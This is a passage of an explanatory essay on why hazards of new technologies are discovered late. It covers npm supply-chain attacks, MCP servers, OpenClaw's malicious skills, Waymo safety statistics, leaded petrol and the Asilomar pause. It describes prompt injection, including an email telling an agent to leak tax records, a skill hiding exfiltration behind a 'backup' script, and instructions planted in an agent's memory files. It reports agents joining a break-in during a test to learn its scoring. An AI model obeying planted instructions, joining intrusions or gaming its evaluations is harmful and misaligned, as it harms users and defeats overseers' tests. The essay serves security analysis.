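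Developers might also be able to make text-based reasoning more useful for oversight, which would give them more reason to keep it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models directly to produce readable, informative reasoning. This training improved monitorability in several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined, but the researchers had not yet established how well the improvement lasts through further training.

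## What happened when AI agents were given access to accounts and computers?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, accounts or computers as well as answering questions. If it can send email or delete files, a mistake or an attack can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat. Agents also rely on software their users did not write, such as connectors to other services and add-ons for particular tasks. Programmers had been installing strangers' code in much the same way for more than a decade, and attackers had learned to exploit the practice.

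### Installing code written by strangers

A package is code that its maintainers publish for others to reuse, and a package registry is an online collection of packages. The main registry for the programming language JavaScript is npm, which opened in 2010. A programmer can use one npm command to install a package and every package it depends on, directly or indirectly.

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped the dependencies between npm packages up to April 2018 and found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Anyone could publish on npm, nobody systematically checked the code, and each package could do anything the program using it could do. An attacker who stole a very small number of maintainer accounts could have put malicious code into most of the registry.

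In July 2018 someone used a stolen account to publish a version of eslint-scope, a popular npm package, that tried to send users' files to a remote server. The attack used an install script, a small program that npm ran automatically when users installed the package.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from stolen accounts. Programmers could also protect themselves by locking every package they used to an exact version, which blocks malicious updates but also security fixes.

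In September 2025 a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The program searched for passwords and access keys, logged in to npm with the developer's stolen credentials, and added itself to other packages. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes that some of the infected packages came from CrowdStrike, a security company.

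GitHub, which runs npm, responded by changing several defaults. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running the install scripts of other people's packages unless a project allowed them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that version's release in July. GitHub also added an option that requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second login factor. Its automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing a new release, which gives people time to notice a bad one.

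So the feature that the eslint-scope attacker used in 2018 stayed on by default for another eight years. Switching scripts off breaks working projects, because some popular packages need their scripts to install properly. But pnpm, another installer for the same packages, had already switched them off by default in January 2025, according to a blog post by Stéphane Robert.

Attacks have continued. The security team Unit 42 reported that on 1 June 2026 someone used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 of the company's packages. GitHub mainly advises maintainers to replace long-lived passwords with temporary publishing passes, but in this case the attacker got Red Hat's own release system to request the passes. Microsoft analysed another npm worm that could also spread between developers by planting settings files for Claude, Anthropic's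 AI model, in its victims' projects.

### One connector for every service

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Without a standard, someone has to write a separate connector for each combination of application and service, so connecting 10 applications to 100 services would take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 110. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares MCP to a USB-C port.

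The connector on the service's side is called a server. When an AI application connects to a server, it requests a list of the available tools, such as one that looks up the weather, and gives the model a description of each. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details. The application then sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

In the threshold model, a common protocol lowers *c* for every developer at once, because developers who switch to another company's model can keep the same servers. It also creates a network effect, since each new server makes every compatible application more useful. But anyone can publish a server, and one installed on a user's computer runs with that user's access to files and accounts.

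Guo and colleagues collected listings from six MCP marketplaces over 14 days in 2025. They discarded placeholders, inactive copies and projects with no working code. Of the 17,630 entries, 8,401 (48%) were valid, including 8,060 servers and 341 client programs that connect to them.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 21,643 servers in the protocol's official public registry in August 2026. The two censuses cannot be combined into a growth rate because they used different sources and Kraishan's total does not exclude placeholders.

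Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of these servers and searched it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. The search flagged 11.1 percent of the servers for a high-severity weakness, but many of these findings were false. For example, it flagged 1,373 servers for accepting network connections without proper checks. Kraishan examined 42 of those findings by hand and judged 30 to be real, which implies about 980 real cases, or 6.8 percent of the servers. Correcting the other types of weakness similarly gives an estimate of about 7.6 percent of servers with a high-severity weakness. One person made all these judgements, so the estimate is somewhat subjective.

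Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry, 40.6 percent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, which Kraishan calls a silent change. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which are probably harmless. The 370 servers (4.2 percent) that moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user has a way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of the tools themselves, so a tool's behavior could change without leaving any trace there.

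### OpenClaw's first months

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released a personal assistant called Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and Steinberger renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026, the second time to OpenClaw. The owner sends a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and OpenClaw uses a language model to carry it out on the owner's computer. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026), it can read and write files, run commands, control a web browser and install its own add-ons. People could use it without knowing how to program.

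*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces OpenClaw's growth in GitHub stars, which people give to software projects they like. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in the four days after its final change of name. By 3 March it had more than 250,000 and had overtaken React, a tool for building web pages that had taken ten years to collect slightly fewer. A star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone installed the program. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, is better evidence of use. It counted the installations visible on the public internet, which rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Most required an access token before a visitor could do anything.

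OpenClaw could ask its owner to approve risky commands, but according to a Microsoft assessment cited by Li and colleagues, most users set it to always allow them. OpenClaw also stored the access keys for other services unencrypted. An early flaw let an attacker take over an installation if its owner clicked a malicious link. Steinberger's project fixed this on 29 January, but Techzine reported soon afterwards that most installations in one scan were running older versions.

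### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, consist of written instructions for the agent, often with some code. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's registry, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the end of January and found that 341 were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of these to what seems to have been a single campaign. The skills in that campaign had professional-looking instructions that told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 5 February, researchers at Antiy, another security firm, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

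Other counts found very different shares of malicious skills:

- By 16 February Koi had found 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen from 12 percent to less than 8.
- *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the warnings shown on ClawHub marked more than 30 percent of skills as suspicious or malicious.
- *Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of only 76. It includes only skills that reviewers had confirmed by hand, and they did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged.
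- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 among 66,157 skills they collected in April, or just under 1 percent.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of several registries that confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16 percent.

Much of the difference comes from how much proof each study required. Zheng and colleagues describe a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged as malicious by at least one scanner, more than 80 percent were flagged by only one, and less than 1 percent were flagged by all three. The 12 percent figure comes from a small registry during an attack. For the spring of 2026, 1 percent is a more reasonable estimate, though it leaves out any malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues' scanner missed.

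ClawHub has since added malware scanning, but *MalSkills* (2026) reported 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries, all of which already had security checks. Later removals seem to have been more thorough, because on 15 July Zhao and colleagues could still identify only 23 of their 627 skills.

### Restrictions in China, and OpenClaw now

OpenClaw became very popular in China in March 2026, when traffic from Chinese addresses rose about fifteenfold in a month. On 11 March the authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing it on office devices, and told bank employees to declare any copies they had. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which cites Bloomberg for these rules, reports that the cities of Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products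 on OpenClaw. At the end of the month, about half of the visible installations were on machines rented from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the restrictions did not apply to most of those users.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after OpenClaw. Growth slowed after March, but by late April OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and over 40,000 skills in its registry. Zhao and colleagues report that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini now support skills too, and that one marketplace lists more than 2.27 million skill files. Malicious skills may therefore now reach people who don't use OpenClaw.

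### Why counts of exposed machines differ

Censys counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations on the public internet on 31 January. Within two months, other published figures had reached 500,000. Some of the increase was real, but the counts also measured different things.

Scanners have to recognise the program from outside, and CyberDesserts warns that two methods used on the same day can give results that differ by a factor of 1,000. In January, Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already showed the new name. A Censys search on 31 March looked for technical details in the program's replies and found 63,070 instances.

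The counts also depend on the unit and the period. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 over thirteen days, which would include machines online for only part of that time. All these counts leave out installations that owners reached through a private tunnel.

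Trends drawn from mixed sources are unreliable. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure fell by 53 percent between February and the end of March, but it compared a Censys count with SecurityScorecard's earlier figure of 135,000, which *SoK* (2026) also gives. Li and colleagues report second-hand that late-March checks found about 500,000, which would suggest that exposure had nearly quadrupled from 135,000.

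Also, an attacker can't necessarily break into an exposed machine. SecurityScorecard said 63 percent of the installations it saw were vulnerable. Of the 500,000 in Li and colleagues' figure, attackers could directly exploit about 15,000, or 3 percent, through known flaws.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that makes an AI system follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's tax records to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes the attack less likely to work but does not rule it out.

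The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022, six months before AutoGPT became the first agent to attract wide attention. Against a chatbot, a successful attack might produce offensive or embarrassing text. It is much more dangerous against an agent that can see private data, read text from outsiders, and send information or act on other services, because the attacker can use the agent's permissions to steal files or install software. OpenClaw keeps notes that it reads every time it starts, so an attacker who plants an instruction in them can keep influencing it after a restart.

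Nobody has solved the problem as of late 2026. Zheng and colleagues summarise several tests on OpenClaw. In one, its default defences stopped an average of 17 percent of attacks across 47 scenarios, including prompt injection. In another, leading models strongly resisted a single malicious message, but attacks that planted instructions in the agent's files over several steps succeeded 95.5 percent of the time. Researchers designed these attacks to succeed, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would be harmed. They suggest models have improved most against the simplest version of the attack.

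Limiting what a deceived agent can do is more dependable than trying to make an agent that can't be deceived. An agent that reads web pages but has no access to private files has little to leak, and one that needs its owner's approval for every payment can't empty an account without the owner knowing. But people install agents so they can hand over their accounts and stop approving each step, which is why so many OpenClaw users switched the approvals off.

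### Are these mostly old faults?

Kraishan argues that careless default settings are a bigger problem for MCP than exotic attacks on AI. The census looked for tool poisoning, which is prompt injection hidden in a tool's description, and found no examples in 14,353 servers. Far more servers accepted connections without a login. Koi likewise describes the attack on ClawHub as a repeat of what its researchers had seen on npm, including misspelled names to catch people who mistype. Ordinary malware stole the passwords, and in most cases the attackers tricked a person into installing it.

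This is good evidence that many of the hazards are old. The absence of tool poisoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner that searches for known phrases will miss an instruction in unfamiliar wording. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to run a "backup" script whenever it finishes, and the script sends the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks routine on its own, and plenty of legitimate code uploads files, so a checker has to consider the instruction and the script together. Zheng and colleagues report that, in one benchmark, simpler scanners missed up to 89 percent of malicious skills of this general kind.

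Agents can also carry out attacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. They apparently did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Faults inherited from older software explain most of the agent incidents researchers have counted so far, though the researchers' tools were built to find such incidents. Prompt injection is not an inherited fault. Even an old fault can do more harm in an agent, because an agent often has access to its owner's email, files and messages, which a stolen browser add-on rarely has.

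### The six dates

| Date | Malicious npm packages | Malicious OpenClaw skills | Prompt injection in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 2010 | By January 2026 | 2023 |
| Use by half the relevant users | By 2019, among JavaScript programmers | Uncertain | Not reached, among people of working age |
| First serious harm | July 2018 | By February 2026 | Uncertain |
| Accepted explanation | By 2019 | Before the registry opened | September 2022 |
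| Available remedy | By January 2025, for install scripts | Before the registry opened, in part | No complete remedy |
| Remedy in general use | From July 2026, for install scripts | Partly, by July 2026 | Not yet |

(The first row gives the first use of npm, of skills and of agents. Fewer than a fifth of working-age people used any generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, so agents cannot have reached half of them.)

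npm was widely used for at least seven years before it got a safer default for install scripts. Koi found the malicious OpenClaw skills much sooner, partly because its researchers had been following similar attacks on npm and knew what to look for. ClawHub's founders could have used the same experience before they let anyone with a week-old account publish.

Specialists understood prompt injection before agents were in wide use, so it doesn't fit the pattern if the lag ends when specialists agree on the cause. If the lag ends only when a remedy is in general use, it hasn't yet started for the working-age population as a whole, but it will if half of that population adopts agents before anyone finds a way to stop the attack.

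## Why does knowledge of hazards come late?

Security researchers described prompt injection before most people had heard of AI agents, but passengers flew on the Comet airliner for nearly two years before anyone knew how soon its cabin could crack. Much of this difference comes from what it takes to notice each hazard. A good test can reveal some hazards, while others appear only after heavy use, after many years, or once an attacker has a reason to look. People may also have records of the harm but not of how much the technology was used, or they may know about a danger and keep quiet because they profit from it.

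### Tests designed for the previous technology

Engineers design tests around the failures they already know. De Havilland tested its design's strength to make sure windows and doors wouldn't blow out, while the researchers who understood fatigue were mostly studying wings. The ImageNet organisers scored programs on ordinary photographs, so a team could win without learning how easily someone could fool its network. Developers who check AI models by reading their written reasoning may have a similar problem if recurrent depth moves more of the reasoning out of the text.

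Passing an old test is still good evidence about old faults, but people go wrong when they treat it as evidence about new ones, as de Havilland's engineers did with metal fatigue.

### How much use it takes to see a rare failure

Even the right test may be too short. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to about 5 percent when *pn* is 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about

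**3 ÷ n**

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If developers try a new online service on 3,000 tasks and nothing goes wrong, it could still fail once in every thousand tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that would be ten thousand failures a day.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

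That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The table gives the miles needed for this and two harder questions, all at 95 percent confidence:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
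| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row also assumes the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.)

The smaller a safety improvement is, the more driving it takes to prove. If driverless cars reduced deaths by 5 percent, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' fatality rate before they went on sale.

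### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

Waymo, which runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would have been just about enough to show that Waymo's death rate was no higher than theirs.

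At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. With one death in *n* miles, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record no longer rules out a rate worse than the national average. The comparison is rough because the average includes motorways and country roads, and this death hardly shows that the Waymo drove badly. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

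The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or three instead of about 58. The company did this analysis itself, and it counts a crash in this category only after obtaining the police report, so a few recent ones may be missing.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Showing this took far fewer miles than the 161 million in the table because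 the improvement was much larger than 20 percent.

Kalra and Paddock were right that companies could not drive enough test miles to show that self-driving cars were safe. Most of the evidence came from trips with passengers.

An average over so many miles can still hide a new fault. The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial is alike, but Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. A fault introduced by last month's update has had only a month of driving to appear.

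Some situations are also so rare that they barely affect the average. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, hit a woman and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, when it should have stayed where it was. In November 2025 a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A simple rule to always move after a collision, or to never move, would have been wrong in one of these cases.

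### Crashes without mileage

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. American companies have to report crashes that involve their driverless cars but not how far the cars travel, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the other companies' cars crash often for the distance they drive.

The crash reports were hard to use too. The researchers had to read them one by one, a method their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. They judged only 22 percent of 736 crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes almost all the important details from its published reports. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the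 Chinese government releases no crash data.

Steamboat deaths were also hard to interpret until economists estimated how far people had travelled. Information about use is probably even more limited for AI agents. Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the public internet differed by a factor of more than ten, and even a perfect count would not show how many tasks the agents carried out.

### Attackers wait until an attack pays

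The 3/*n* rule doesn't help against attackers, because they don't choose their trials at random. They search for an input that works and then use it repeatedly. A long record without attacks may only mean that nobody has thought the system worth attacking.

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to prepare, succeeds against one user in a hundred, and earns $10 from each victim. It breaks even at 500,000 users. A service with 100,000 users could run for years without an attack and then suffer several in the year it passes half a million, even though its security has not changed. If better tools halve the cost of preparing the attack, it breaks even at 250,000 users.

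These figures are invented, but the history of forged TCP connections fits the idea. The first well-known break-in that used them came nine years after Morris described the technique, when the internet was far larger. A system's success therefore exposes the hazard at about the time the system has become hardest to change.

### Why speed matters even if people find hazards sooner

Some harm takes a certain time to appear however many people are exposed, as with asbestos cancers. If use doubles every *T* months and the harm appears after *L* months, use will have grown in the meantime by a factor of

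**2^(L ÷ T)**

If a harm appears one year after exposure, a technology whose use doubles every two months will be used 64 times as much by the time the first victims fall ill, compared with only 1.26 times as much for one whose use doubles every three years. Someone would have to discover the faster technology's harm within about twenty days to catch it after the same amount of growth.

No technology's use keeps doubling for long, so the formula gives too high a figure once a large share of potential users have adopted it. Even while a company is growing, its use may double less steadily than its totals suggest. Waymo's cumulative mileage more than doubled between September 2025 and June 2026, but its monthly mileage rose only from about 14 million to about 17 million.

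When failures are rare, fast adoption does less damage before the fault is discovered. A fault that occurs once in a million uses will typically appear after about a million uses, whether those take ten years or a week. But the formula applies again once the fault is found, with *L* now the time the repair takes. When researchers broke WEP in 2001, most of the people who would eventually rely on it had not yet bought a Wi-Fi router.

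### Leaded petrol

Several of these delays occurred with leaded petrol, and the people who knew most about it were selling it. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors announced that a little lead in petrol prevented knocking, in which fuel explodes too early in the cylinder and damages the engine. Sutton, in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, notes that people had long known lead was poisonous. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but nobody could patent it.

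In October 1924, a badly designed process at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey gave about two dozen workers lead poisoning. They became confused, then violent, and six died. Around the same time, eleven more workers died at General Motors and DuPont plants, according to an article by Kovarik that Scroll.in republished. New York, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline.

In May 1925 the US Surgeon General, the head of the federal public health service, called a hearing at which many experts warned against leaded petrol. One of them, Yandell Henderson of Yale, had estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall as dust on Fifth Avenue in New York. Midgley falsely insisted that there was no other way to get the same power from petrol.

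A government panel then studied about 250 men in Ohio, mainly drivers and garage workers, over several months. In 1926 it reported no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol, and the local bans ended. The study was another test designed around a known failure. It could have detected the kind of poisoning that had struck the refinery workers, but not slow damage to children. The panel realised that wider use might create dangers it had not seen, and asked for the research to continue.

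Research on lead did continue, but the industry paid for it. Robert Kehoe, a doctor employed by the company that made the additive, was the leading authority on lead for about four decades. He found lead in people who lived far from any traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Kovarik describes the industry-funded scientists as guardians of the criteria for judging lead's health effects. Fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts or regulators had any influence.

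There was some independent evidence. Socialist Alternative's *Killer Gasoline*, a campaigning article, reports that New York's chief medical examiner had the city's street dirt tested and that its lead content rose by half between 1924 and 1934. This increase did not show that anyone was ill.

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe. Patterson had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, and he built an extremely clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. Kehoe had mistaken a common level for a natural one, partly because almost everybody had been exposed to some lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison.

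In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published a study of Massachusetts schoolchildren that measured past lead exposure from their baby teeth. He compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. None had obvious lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on an intelligence test, and teachers found those children more distractible.

By then American lead use was already falling, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which cars had begun to use to clean their exhaust gases. Type Investigations (2000) dates the American ban to 1986, when the legal limit fell to a trace, but selling leaded petrol for road cars did not become illegal until 1996. Americans' average blood lead fell by more than 75 percent. A government study in 1985 had estimated that lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.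 Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because nobody in 1926 could measure small amounts of lead as well as Patterson later could. The panel's finding was defensible as a provisional answer, but it was much harder to justify relying on it for decades while the seller ran the follow-up research.

Other industries have held back knowledge too. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies drowned out independent research on smoking while governments were deciding what to do, and how energy companies had their own projections of damage from climate change. They say AI companies need not have the same motives, but use these cases to argue for outside checks.

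### Should people adopt fast-improving technologies more slowly?

The formula for doubling gives a reason to slow down, but slowing down also delays the benefits. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses an economic model to weigh this tradeoff and finds that the faster a new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it.

In the model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when

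**gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck**

The last term causes the surprising result. The model assumes that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, so the yearly loss grows as the technology improves. It also discounts future losses, as economists do, here by 4 percent a year. A loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a total present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first year's amount. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the multiple is 500. Getting stuck is therefore about seven times worse with a technology that improves slightly faster. Delay also matters less, because more of the benefit lies far in the future.

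Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and assumes that half of the sectors using it could not switch back. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after forty to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one. (In the early years faster growth can favour adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.)

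Private firms would move too early, since they count only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors, because the most profitable use can harm other people. Leaded petrol is a good example, since refiners profited from a fuel that exposed other people's children to lead.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Some sectors get stuck.** If everyone could switch back at once, the right-hand side would be zero and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was better.
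- **Damage grows with capability.** If damage stayed the same while the benefits grew, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt sooner.
- **The damage is large.** The published abstract by Acemoglu and Lensman adds this condition, and in the main version of the model the damage is at least as great as the new technology's output.
- **People learn by waiting.** The evidence builds up at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do.

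The history of technology supports the first assumption well, although being stuck usually lasts for years rather than forever. The second seems plausible for AI agents, since an agent that is better at using a computer can do more harm, but it doesn't hold for every technology. For example, a faster jet need not have a weaker cabin. The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge great uncertainty about the numbers behind them.

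### The case for learning by use

The last assumption is the most disputed. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real use, because problems come to light sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman also allow that early use might help people learn, but leave the question for later research.

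On this view, waiting means losing knowledge as well as benefits. If Waymo had stayed off public roads until it could prove its cars were safe, it would never have collected the miles that now support its safety record. Waiting can also lead to more deaths when the old technology is dangerous. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

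But learning from use doesn't require everyone to use the technology. Needleman's evidence came from 158 children, while millions breathed the exhaust. Exposing more people would not have made the effect on children appear sooner, and widespread exposure made it harder to find unexposed people for comparison. Carefully following a small group can reveal more about a slow harm like this one than exposing a whole population that nobody is studying.

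*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. But a small experiment cannot show what happens when everyone uses a technology at once. That matters for jobs and misinformation, and it was the 1926 panel's worry about lead. A small experiment will also miss very rare failures. If a fault kills one person per 100 million miles, a trial of a million miles has about a 99 percent chance of recording no deaths from it.

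## What has shortened the delay, and has safety ever come first?

A small trial can reveal a hazard while few people are exposed to it, but only if everyone else waits. In 1974, biologists held off on some of their most promising experiments before anyone had been harmed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg to object. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, and he gave up the experiment.

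By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. One kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists disliked it.

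The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. A few lawyers and 16 journalists joined about 150 scientists, who agreed that work should resume under safeguards. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports only four or five votes against, one of them from James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules.

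According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the scientists at Asilomar had agreed on the principles of designing containment into every experiment and matching its strength to the estimated risk. The NIH turned these into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, when experience suggested that the dangers were small.

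Several things made the pause feasible. Few laboratories could do the work, and the NIH paid for most of it and could withdraw the money. The people asking for the pause were giving up their own experiments, so their colleagues had little reason to suspect their motives. The pause covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months. Nobody yet had a product to sell. Berg doubts that the same method would work for later disputes such as the one over embryonic stem cells, where people had already taken sides for financial or religious reasons.

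There were some commercial interests, though. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Most people at Asilomar did not know this. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and even university scientists sometimes ignored them. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and carried on for a month after they discovered the mistake.

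Critics also object to what the scientists left off the agenda. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent too. Berg replies that these uses were still far off and that the meeting had only three days. His answer is fair for human engineering but weaker for weapons, because the Soviet Union already had a secret biological weapons programme.

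Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and that most experts now agree with those who saw no risk. This looks like an unnecessary precaution of the kind that the European Environment Agency's editors could not find, though it imposed a fairly small burden for a precaution. It also shows that scientists can act before a technology spreads, but not that they would have recognised a real danger in time.

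### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. The driver therefore sat next to the kerb, with a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters rejected switching to the right, but Parliament ordered the switch in 1963.

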